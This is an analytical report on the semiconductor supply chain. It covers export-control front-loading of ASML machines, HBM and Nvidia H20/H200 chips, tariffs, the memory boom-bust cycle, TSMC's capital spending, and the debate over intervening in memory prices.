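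Better information could help even without new contracts. Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that chipmakers forecast in ranges, such as five to ten machines a year, and narrow them over time. A toolmaker could then safely prepare for five machines and hold off on the rest. The chipmaker in their study later redesigned its forecasting system along these lines. Ulrich and colleagues propose a monthly survey of demand and inventories that would use encryption to combine the answers without revealing any company's figures. The answers would not affect who gets chips, so companies would have little reason to inflate them, although some might still try to mislead competitors.

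Smoother ordering can reduce swings in orders but cause shortages. In Arief's simulation with real sales data, the ratio fell from 66,076 to 857 when each company ordered only half of what it needed to reach its target. In a version with artificial demand, where companies ordered 30 per cent of what they needed, the distributor was almost always out of stock. A cloud company racing to build data centres would be unlikely to accept such shortages.

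Long-term contracts can make a forecast binding in stages. Lee and colleagues describe a contract in which the buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and then has to buy the amount it last forecast. For machines with lead times of a year or more, the stages would have to be much longer, and more could change in the meantime.

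A simpler option is a prepayment that the buyer loses if it cancels. If the prepayment covers the toolmaker's loss on a cancelled machine, the toolmaker has no financial reason to wait for the firm order. It also makes phantom orders expensive. With a 20 per cent deposit, a chipmaker that reserved five EUV machines it didn't need would put about €200 million at risk.

But someone still has to bear the policy risk, as with prepaid chips. A chipmaker that will lose its deposit if an export licence fails has more reason to wait before ordering. A clause refunding the deposit if a government blocks the sale would make the chipmaker willing to order early again, but the toolmaker would again have a reason to start building the machine late. Buyers with fabs in several countries are probably best placed to bear the risk, provided the contract and the export rules let them send the machine to another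 site.

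## Trade and company data: buying before export controls and tariffs take effect

A buyer that expects an export ban can try to stock up before it begins, which economists call front-loading. Suppose a Chinese company uses 100 memory stacks a month and learns that a ban will start in three months. If it buys 200 a month until then, it will have 300 in stock when the ban starts, enough for three more months of normal work. The supplier's sales to the company double until the ban starts, then fall to zero.

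A tariff would cause the same rush to buy, but the company would start buying again once it had used up its stock. After a ban, the sales don't return, and most of the drop is due to how strict the rule is. The change in the rule causes the rush and can also lead suppliers to build, waste or fail to build capacity.

### Chinese orders for chipmaking machines

Chinese chipmakers bought far more lithography machines as Dutch export controls tightened. The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion machines, which print coarser patterns than EUV machines, in September 2023. ASML could still ship some of them to China until the end of that year. According to ASML's annual accounts, its sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion (14 per cent of total sales) in 2022 to €7.3 billion (26 per cent) in 2023 and €10.2 billion (36 per cent) in 2024.

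If China's share had stayed at 14 per cent, ASML would have sold almost €10 billion less there in 2023 and 2024 combined. This is an upper limit on front-loading, and the true amount was probably well below it. China's share of machine sales peaked at nearly half in the first six months of 2024, after the deadline had passed. In the preceding two years, ASML had also delivered fewer than half of the machines its Chinese customers wanted, and it caught up when chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Many of the machines were for older kinds of chips that the rules didn't restrict. Fear of further controls probably added to the orders, but sales figures can't separate its effect from these other causes.

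China's share of ASML's machine sales has since fallen gradually. ASML expected it to drop to a little over 20 per cent in 2025, but it was still about a third that year. The company forecasts 20 per cent for 2026, which is above the 2022 level. If Chinese chipmakers had only been buying early, their orders should have fallen well below the 2022 level while they used up the surplus.

The surge in Chinese orders came as ASML's sales to all other countries fell from about €20.3 billion in 2023 to €18.1 billion in 2024. Chinese orders brought in revenue until AI demand picked up, and may have helped pay for the company's current expansion. They don't seem to have misled ASML about demand, because it warned investors several times that China's share of sales would fall. Its planned expansion of EUV output also can't depend on Chinese customers, who aren't allowed to buy EUV machines.

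### Seven million memory stacks in one month

The HBM episode was much shorter. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024, and they took full effect at the end of that month. The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone. If most of them held 16 gigabytes, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth

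7 million × 16 × ($12 to $15) ≈ $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion

Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor uses four such stacks, so the shipments would have been enough for about 1.75 million processors. The stockpile delayed the ban's effect on Chinese chip designers.

Epoch AI's own figures provide a partial check. It estimated world HBM sales from suppliers' revenues and market shares, then subtracted what the four leading American AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) had used.

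| Period | World HBM sales | Four US designers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 7.5 | 4.85 | 2.65 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 6.5 | 5.56 | 0.94 |
| All of 2024 | 18 | 12.1 | 5.9 |
| All of 2025 | 35 | 31.5 | 3.5 |

*Billions of dollars, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.*

Everyone else's share was about a third throughout 2024, which puts their third-quarter purchases at $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. Their fourth-quarter purchases were about $1 billion higher. That increase is less than the value of Samsung's December shipments, which is consistent with Chinese companies planning to buy some of the memory anyway. But the last column also includes other chip designers' purchases, unsold stock and estimation errors, and Epoch AI is less confident in its quarterly figures than its annual ones.

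In the next quarter, the four American designers bought $0.7 billion more, but everyone else bought $1.7 billion less, so world sales fell by $1 billion. A memory maker might have concluded in the spring of 2025 that demand was weakening and cut its plans. But by the fourth quarter, world sales had reached $11.2 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and mentions reports that large customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. If the slump discouraged any expansion, the effect was probably brief.

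### Where the memory went

Export controls that close the Chinese market also leave more memory for buyers elsewhere. American chip designers' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 90 per cent in 2025, and Nvidia's share alone rose from 46 to 69 per cent. Epoch AI attributes the rise to the export controls and to the larger amount of memory in each new chip. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the older H100.

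How much of the American gain came from the controls depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Buyers other than the four designers would have bought $2.4 billion more HBM in 2025 if they had matched their 2024 spending, and about $8 billion more if they had kept their share of a market that nearly doubled. The controls may therefore have freed up 8 to 25 per cent of the HBM that American designers used in 2025. Even the lower figure may be too high, since American companies short of memory could have outbid Chinese buyers without any controls.

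The four designers used $19.4 billion more HBM than the year before. Most of the increase came from new production, as world HBM sales rose by $17 billion. In 2025 the controls probably mainly changed who owned AI chips and had little effect on how many there were worldwide.

### The H20, built for a market that closed

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful processor, mainly for China, where American rules barred it from selling its best chips. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April officials said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

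Nvidia (2025) reported that during the quarter it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the new requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for components it had promised to buy.

It is hard to tell whether Chinese companies had been buying early. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024 and again in the first quarter of 2025, so deliveries did not jump. But Nvidia's planned sales were much larger than those it had already made. Its customers may have feared a ban or simply needed more chips.

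The unsold H20 stock is easier to interpret. Epoch AI puts it at 600,000 to 700,000 finished chips, almost two quarters' sales, and assumes that Nvidia completed over 90 per cent of them between January and April 2025. Advanced packaging was then the tightest stage of production. The four American designers used 98 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the next. The H20 belongs to the same family as Nvidia's full-strength H200, so each H20 probably used about as much packaging capacity as an H200. Nvidia sold about 680,000 H200s in the last quarter of 2024, roughly the number of H20s it was left with.

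Here a sudden change in the rules wasted capacity that could have made chips for other buyers. If the government had announced the same ban a year earlier, Nvidia could have used the capacity for something else. Nvidia reduced the loss by selling some of the chips outside China, and it reversed $180 million of the charge. AMD did better with its own model for China, the MI308X. It wrote off $800 million of stock and recovered $360 million later in 2025, when it obtained licences.

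In August 2025 the US government said it would allow H20 sales again in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, but later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation to that effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political issues were resolved, but it sold only about $50 million. VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls, attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Lifting the restriction was therefore not enough to restore demand.

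### The H200, allowed by Washington and held up by Beijing

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, and American rules barred its sale to China until President Trump allowed it after a summit with President Xi in 2025. In January 2026 the government began reviewing export applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Approval depended partly on officials' discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau that issues the licences pressed his staff to issue them faster.

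Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably intended them for China. If so, the supplier built up stock before an export rule was loosened. But Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia made the chips, and the H200 also had buyers elsewhere, so the stock doesn't prove that Nvidia built it up in expectation of an export licence.

This time the Chinese government held back the sales. More Chinese companies had American licences by July, but Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import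 licenses*. By November about 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Kress then announced that shipments had stopped, without saying why or for how long.

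Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Unable to get enough H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. The combined list price was over $35 billion, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China that quarter. Some of these orders may be precautionary, since buyers inflate their orders during shortages, and Nvidia's suppliers would be unwise to expand based on these orders alone.

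While the chips stay in Hong Kong, their computing power is unused, but the loss is small on a world scale. JPMorgan estimated in June that chipmakers would ship 16.3 million new AI chips in 2026, so the Hong Kong stock equals about 4 per cent of that year's shipments. Its computing power equals a smaller share, because most new chips are faster than the H200.

### The condition that American customers lose nothing

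Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that, under the American licence policy for the H200, an exporter must show that sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to customers in the United States. The effect on that capacity depends on whether the chips have already been made and which component is scarcest.

Exporting chips already in stock doesn't affect future production, because they need no new memory or packaging. But if the test counts finished chips as capacity, exporting them could still deprive an American customer who wanted those chips.

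New H200s, by contrast, each need 141 gigabytes of HBM, so two use almost as much memory as one B300. When memory limits production, as it did in late 2025, every two H200s that Nvidia makes for China could mean one fewer B300 for someone else. Packaging was less of a problem by then, because the four American designers were using only about 84 per cent of TSMC's capacity. An exporter would have failed the test because of packaging in early 2025 and because of memory by the end of the year.

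The condition also adds uncertainty for Nvidia, which has to plan production months before officials consider its application, without knowing which component will be scarce by then. It can reduce that uncertainty by exporting only old stock, but then the licences give memory makers and TSMC no reason to add capacity for China.

### Tariffs and early imports

In 2025, American buyers had a strong incentive to import AI chips early. The United States exempted chips from the broad tariffs it introduced that April, and extended the exemption to servers within days, but it also threatened a separate tariff on semiconductors. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, buying a $3 million server three months early would cost a cloud company about $75,000 in interest. A 25 per cent tariff would cost it $750,000. Buying early is therefore worthwhile if the company thinks there is more than a one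 in ten chance that the tariff will take effect within those three months.

Few companies could act on this incentive, because suppliers had few spare chips to sell. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call says that cloud providers were sold out and lists memory and chip fabrication among the limits on supply. Buyers can order earlier in such a market, but total deliveries can't rise much until factories make more chips.

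Nvidia's revenue gives a rough test of whether customers moved deliveries forward. Sales that would have grown from 100 in one quarter to 120 in the next would instead fall from 112 to 108 if customers moved a tenth of the second quarter's purchases into the first. Nvidia's revenue did not fall this way. Its revenue excluding the H20 was about $39.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and at least $46 billion in the next, and Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives a total of $57 billion for the quarter after that. Large-scale front-loading of finished AI chips in the spring of 2025 is therefore unlikely, unless later orders from other customers filled the gap.

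This test can't rule out a smaller rush or one confined to the United States. Nvidia sells worldwide, and a company could have moved servers it already owned into the United States sooner than planned. Customs records would capture those shipments, but imports of AI servers were also rising because of the boom. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look for an unusual drop in imports after the threat had passed, but the threat of a wider chip tariff continued into 2026.

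The tariff that accompanied the H200 licences gave American data centres little reason to buy chips early. According to AsiaOne, the 25 per cent charge applied to chips that entered the United States on their way to China. It made those exports less profitable but did not raise the price of chips that American companies bought for their own use.

Early imports can temporarily add computing power. If a data centre has the space and electricity to run a server that arrives three months early, it gains three months of extra computing. Otherwise, the server sits in a warehouse and loses value as newer models appear.

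### Processors looking for new buyers

Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's newest processors, but they could rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new restrictions on these rentals. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), exporters will need a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and the rule takes effect after 90 days.

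The delay gives data centres in places such as Southeast Asia until about mid-February 2027 to take delivery of chips. They seem unlikely to hurry, because a chip delivered in time is worth little extra to an owner that expects to lose its Chinese tenants anyway. By early December it was too soon for any rush to appear in company accounts.

SemiAnalysis expects sellers to redirect some of these chips to the United States. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* in late November that prices there had already begun to fall. An index of rental deals for the B300 was down 24 per cent since mid-October, and the market rate for an H200 had fallen by 16 per cent since early November. SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters of newer Nvidia chips by 20 to 35 per cent. B300 rents began to fall a month before officials published the new rule, so its publication can't have started the fall, although some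 owners may have expected the rule. SpaceX also had its own reason to cut prices, since most of its leases are short and many new chips will arrive in 2027.

Cheaper chips help AI developers immediately, but lower rents make new data centres less profitable. If export controls diverted enough processors to cause a glut, companies might order fewer new ones. The compute stock would eventually grow more slowly, which could in theory undo part of the original gain.

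Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers showed no sign of that. Its commitments to buy components and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026), although the company expected no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in the next quarter. Nvidia (2026) had made the same assumption in August.

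China had become a small part of Nvidia's business by then. The H20 brought in almost 12 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter of 2025 when the licence requirement was introduced. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Nvidia might have ordered even more from its suppliers if the Chinese market had been open and predictable, but they would have struggled to deliver it because memory was sold out.

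## The spending record: booms, busts and cautious chipmakers

Memory was sold out in 2026 partly because its makers had cut their spending in 2022 and 2023. Chipmakers have long cut investment in bad years, whatever the rules were, and then run short when demand returned. The cuts may therefore not have been a response to export controls and subsidies, though both were changing quickly at the time.

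### How a shortage turns into a glut

When demand exceeds what the world's fabs can make, output can hardly rise for two years or more, so prices rise instead. Memory prices react most, because one maker's chips can usually replace another's. High prices make new fabs look profitable to every maker, so several approve them within months of each other. The shortage continues while they build, which may attract still more projects. The new capacity then arrives together, often after demand has slowed.

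Prices can fall a long way before anyone stops producing. Suppose a memory chip costs $3 to make, of which $2 pays for the fab and $1 for materials, power and labour. The $2 is already spent, so a maker loses less by selling the chip for $1.50 than by leaving the fab idle. It can still save money on the next fab, so it cancels orders for machines and postpones buildings. These cuts do little to reduce the present glut but leave the maker short of capacity a few years later.

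The global financial crisis set off an extreme drop in spending on chipmaking equipment, from over $44 billion in 2007 to less than $17 billion in 2009, according to figures from the trade association SEMI quoted in *Semi Cyclicality Getting Wilder* (Manners, 2010). Chip sales had fallen because customers bought fewer chips, while prices held up, according to the research firm Semico. Fab owners stopped investing anyway, and Semico expected too little capacity and higher prices as demand recovered.

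Tan and Mathews, in *Cyclical industrial dynamics* (2010), showed that chip cycles differ both from the business cycle and from the much longer life cycle of a technology. Tan (2011), in *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector*, tested whether past changes in one series help to predict another, and found that the share of capacity in use changes first, then sales, then prices. In the summer of 2026, TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6 per cent of capacity, about four points above analysts' expectations (S&P Global, 2026), so by that indicator its boom was not about to end.

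The last two memory downturns were severe and affected both DRAM, the working memory from which HBM is built, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. The industry's statistics organisation, WSTS, puts world memory sales at about $158 billion in 2018 and $106 billion in 2019, a fall of a third. Sales recovered to $154 billion in 2021, then dropped by 40 per cent to $92 billion in 2023. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) that year, and Samsung's chip division lost almost twice as much.

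Micron cut its capex from about $12 billion in its 2022 financial year to $7 billion in 2023. In October 2022 SK Hynix said it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half. OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later. A fab begun in 2023 would have produced useful quantities of memory some time between 2025 and 2028, during the present shortage.

### Do remembered busts make chipmakers too cautious?

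People who have lived through bad markets take fewer financial risks. In a 2011 article, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used decades of American household surveys to show that people who had experienced low stock returns during their lives were less willing to take such risks and less likely to own shares. Each person's experience was a weighted average of past returns, in which the weight on a year k years ago is proportional to

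(age − k)^λ

The larger λ is, the faster old memories fade. Their estimates of λ were mostly between 1 and 2. Suppose the same rule, with λ = 1.5, applied to an executive in 2026 who joined the chip industry 30 years earlier, counting from the start of the career instead of from birth. The 2023 downturn would then weigh about three times as much as the 2009 one. Memory-chip executives decided on new fabs in 2024 and 2025 with huge losses fresh in their minds.

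Households are an imperfect guide to companies with boards and planning departments. It is also hard to tell when a cautious executive is overreacting, because one who has seen several gluts knows something true about the industry. And experience does not always produce caution. When TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive during the 2009 slump, he more than doubled the company's capex for the next year, from $2.7 billion to $5.9 billion. *Strategy and the crystal cycle*, a study of flat-panel display makers, describes an industry that new firms managed to enter only during downturns.

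Some economists think capital-heavy industries tend instead to invest too much during booms. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk shipping, where new vessels also take years to arrive. When ships earned a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and then earned low returns. Greenwood and Hanson think this happens because owners overestimate how long booms will last and partly overlook the ships their competitors are ordering.

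A simple calculation shows how the mistakes combine. Let G be the extra capacity that firms think the market will need when new plants open, and θ the share of the industry's building that they foresee. They keep ordering until the building they foresee fills the gap, so total investment I is

I = G / θ

If the market will need 6 more units, but firms expect it to need 9 and foresee only two thirds of what the industry is building, together they build 13.5 units, more than twice what the market needs.

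The three companies that make nearly all DRAM watch each other closely, so they should find it easier to foresee each other's fabs than shipping's many small owners do to foresee each other's orders. An unwanted fab also costs its owner more than an unwanted ship, which the owner can sell or move to another route. Still, the memory makers' spending before 2019 and 2022 looks much like the shipping pattern. Chipmakers may well build too much late in a boom and too little after a bust. In that case, caution after past busts would mainly delay their response to a new source of demand, and their average capacity over the whole cycle might be about right.

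If chipmakers usually overinvest, their returns over a full cycle should be poor. But on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang reported a return on equity of 35 per cent for 2025 and said a return in the high twenties was achievable "through the cycle". A company that expects to earn that much across booms and busts is probably turning down expansions that would earn 12 or 15 per cent. The high average return isn't proof of this, because old, fully depreciated fabs raise it well above what a new fab would earn.

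### TSMC and the argument over its "brake"

In January 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, blamed TSMC's caution for the shortage of AI chips and argued that the company had slowed the whole AI build-out. TSMC raised its capex sharply in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, but cut it in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT set off a surge in spending by cloud companies.

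| Year | Capex | Revenue | Capex as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17.2 | 45.5 | 38% |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 33% |
| 2026 (plan) | 60–64 | about 176 | about 35% |

*TSMC's capex and revenue in billions of dollars, from the company's accounts and forecasts.*

Thompson cites executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all said in late 2025 that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had asked cloud companies whether electricity was holding them back. They told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

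TSMC's two years of lower spending can't account for the whole gap. If it had kept capex at the 2022 level, it would have spent about $12 billion more in 2023 and 2024 combined, roughly half the cost of one large fab. It would have had to raise capex by 20 per cent a year to spend an extra $36 billion. That would have been a bold decision in early 2023, when its revenue was falling and AI processors brought in only about 6 per cent of it. Packaging was also the tightest stage of production until early 2025, and new packaging lines take less time to build than new fabs. The cuts probably matter more for chip supply from 2026 onwards than for earlier shortages.

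Thompson doesn't think TSMC behaved irrationally. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs come from its plant, and those costs continue when orders stop. In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because spending $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC". He had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies they supply, and had checked their finances.

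In Thompson's view, the cloud companies bear the other half of the risk, since they lose revenue if TSMC builds too little. In a hypothetical example, a fab costs $20 billion and brings TSMC $30 billion in today's money if AI demand lasts, but nothing if it doesn't. TSMC should build if it thinks the chance of lasting demand is above 67 per cent. If the cloud companies would earn a further $40 billion from the fab's chips, it is worthwhile for TSMC and the cloud companies together once the chance is above 29 per cent. Between those two probabilities, TSMC sensibly declines to build and the world gets too few chips, even if rules are stable and past gluts haven't made it cautious.

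A prepayment narrows the gap. If cloud companies pay TSMC $10 billion in advance, which it keeps whatever happens and deducts from the price later, it should build once the chance is above 50 per cent. Thompson would prefer that cloud companies help make Samsung and Intel viable rivals, because he thinks TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing customers to them.

In April, TSMC told investors to expect spending near the top of its January range, according to TechInsights' *Order Activity Stabilizes After Slight Cooldown* (2026). In July it raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global. Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* attributes the increase to larger cloud budgets for 2027. Wei now expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, although he didn't rule out a dip before then.

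He still discounted what customers told him. Each one gave him an honest forecast, he said in July, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth" (TSMC). Several cloud companies can each expect to win the same business, so their forecasts add up to more than the market will buy. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data-centre buildings and the supply of server racks to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

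By October Wei sounded much bolder. According to 张, he told analysts that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way and no intention of leaving business to others. That fits Thompson's view that competition would make the company invest more. Wei had already said in July that TSMC always considers the competition when it thinks about its business. But when an analyst asked about Samsung, which is rich from memory profits, and Intel, which has American government support, he replied that there was no shortcut and that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more than money. If support for Intel still led TSMC to build more, then policy has increased investment, but growing orders could also explain TSMC's decisions.

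The higher budget buys less capacity than it seems to. TSMC warned in January that producing a given number of 2-nanometre wafers a month requires substantially more capex than producing the same number at 3 nanometres. The company is also investing a far smaller share of its revenue than in 2021. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that it kept the same budget in October while raising its sales forecast. Machines were scarce, so it may have been unable to spend much more before the end of the year. Analysts' average forecast for its 2027 capex is $75 billion, and the highest, from UBS, is $90 billion.

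### Memory makers in the shortage of 2026

Memory makers had suffered much worse losses than TSMC, and they too began to spend more before the shortage peaked. Micron's capex nearly doubled from 2023 to 2025, to $13.8 billion, and in December 2025 it planned about $20 billion for its next financial year. Memory sales grew far faster than capex. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts 2027 sales of $1.15 trillion for DRAM, up 69 per cent, and $419 billion for NAND, up 29 per cent. These forecasts imply combined sales of about $1 trillion in 2026, roughly eleven times the 2023 figure. Most of the increase comes from higher prices.

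The memory shortage began with cuts to memory fabs, and the high prices it has caused may also reduce what data centre owners can spend on other equipment. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that memory would take up 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, when their total capex would grow by 50 per cent. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go on processors, buildings, power and everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on everything other than memory. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for memory revenue, so the reduction may be smaller.

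NAND makers have invested little of this money. TrendForce estimates that their capex will be $29.9 billion in 2027, 27 per cent more than in 2026 but only 7 per cent of expected sales (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). Micron, which makes both kinds of memory, spent almost 40 per cent of its revenue on capex in its 2022 financial year. The difference is partly due to higher prices, which increase revenue without making fabs more expensive. NAND makers also expect to produce 25 to 30 per cent more in 2027, partly by stacking more layers of memory cells on each wafer and storing more data in each cell. Even so, they are investing more cautiously than shipowners do in a boom.

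Long-term contracts have made it safer for chipmakers to expand. SK Hynix told investors in October that such contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including contracts still under negotiation, it has in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM until 2029. But nearly half of its capacity for those two years still has no signed long-term contract, and signed contracts help only if buyers honour them.

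There is some evidence that buyers keep their long-term contracts. In late 2026 some Chinese cloud companies cut their server DRAM orders for the following year, but only those outside their long-term contracts, and American buyers quickly bought the DRAM they gave up. These commitments seem much firmer than the soft orders for machines that Terwiesch and colleagues studied, nearly half of which never led to a purchase. But demand for DRAM was strong at the time, which made the contracts easy to keep, since buyers would have had to pay more elsewhere.

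Some large customers have reportedly gone further and offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. This removes the company's risk of losing the cost of the line, but more supply also lowers the price of everything else it sells. Suppose a maker sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $1.40 making each one, for a gross margin of 86 per cent, the figure that made Wei say in July he was jealous of memory companies. If a customer pays for a line that makes 10 more units, the maker's profit falls if the extra supply lowers the price by more than about 8 per cent.

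### The dispute over memory prices

High prices brought calls for governments to act. In June 2026 a coalition of chip users urged the Trump administration to act quickly because AI data centres were using up the memory that other industries needed. The shortage could raise prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications, according to *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026).

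SEMI, whose members include Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, replied in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 1 July. The group warned that any attempt to influence prices or production would make the shortage worse, according to *Chip sector group writes letter to treasury secretary Scott Bessent* (2026). Morales (2026) reports in *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention* that SEMI proposed tax deductions for consumer electronics instead. The deductions would help consumers pay the high prices but would not lower them.

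The memory makers have an interest in keeping their profits, but the argument has some force. Memory fabs earn most of their money in good years. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and earns $10 billion in each of two boom years and $1 billion in each of three ordinary years, for a total of $23 billion. A price cap that takes away a third of the boom profits reduces the total to about $16 billion, and the fab is no longer worth building. By Maoz's argument, a cap set well above the prices at which makers would build anyway shouldn't delay them, but officials can't easily tell what those prices are.

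At 2026 profit margins, a new fab would still have been very profitable under a moderate cap if prices stayed high. The greater danger is that makers would expect officials to limit their profits in every future boom without helping with their losses in every bust. Even the threat of a cap could create that expectation, so policy uncertainty might plausibly reduce investment in this case. The threat came too late to have caused the shortage, and there is no sign yet in the makers' public plans that it has slowed their investment.

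A government could also order DRAM makers to supply certain customers first. This order would take effect much faster than a price cap, because it needs no new fab. If officials reserved DRAM for carmakers and hospitals, cloud companies would get less, and the AI compute stock would grow more slowly within months.

### Falling NAND prices

NAND prices showed the first signs of a turn. After about 18 months of increases, suppliers began to say that prices could go no higher, and the Japanese maker Kioxia became more cautious about the next quarter (Han, 2026, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*). TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) described a steep drop in November. Contract prices usually lag prices for immediate delivery, and TrendForce still expected contract prices to rise by 8 to 13 per cent in the fourth quarter, fall by up to 5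 per cent in the first quarter of 2027, and then fall for all kinds of NAND.

NAND makers faced growing supply and falling demand. The Chinese company YMTC had become the third-largest maker, with 14 per cent of shipments. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for solid-state drives by more than American companies added. The Chinese companies had large stocks, their AI services were slow to earn money, and they couldn't get enough AI processors to use with the drives.

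DRAM prices may take longer to fall than NAND prices. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2028 as TrendForce's central date for a broad fall in conventional DRAM prices. Samsung also expects the memory shortage to last until 2028, because fabs and machines take time to build. A fall in NAND prices alone needn't slow the growth of AI compute. Companies that make both may even switch some NAND production space to DRAM, which would ease the tighter DRAM shortage.

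The danger is that chipmakers read the fall as the start of another bust and cut spending across the board, as they did in 2022. SK Hynix's contracts make that less likely this time. Kim Yong-kwan, a Samsung chip executive, said in November that smaller cloud companies, some of which are short of money, make up only about 8 per cent of the market.

### Market power, missing space and doubts about demand

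Memories of past busts are one of several possible explanations for why chipmakers may expand slowly. Guaranteed buyers should make companies build faster if they mainly fear a glut, but should make little difference if they are using market power to keep prices high. SK Hynix has sold nearly all its output until 2029, so fear of weak demand no longer explains much of any delay in its expansion. The company either prefers high margins or can't expand faster.

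Physical limits are probably the main obstacle now. Makers that stopped building in 2022 and 2023 have few empty clean rooms, and HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of data. Machines are also scarce. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* reports that toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron face manufacturing limits of their own. In April Wei said that TSMC was trying to bring forward all the equipment it could (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend*). Past busts still have an effect, though, because the earlier cuts left makers with so little space.

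The difference between NAND and DRAM prices is weak evidence of market power. More companies make NAND, its output is set to rise by 25 to 30 per cent, and its price is starting to fall. Three companies control DRAM, and its price is still rising. This would fit with three firms finding it easier to restrain output than six. But AI servers also need DRAM more urgently than NAND storage, so the two prices would have diverged anyway.

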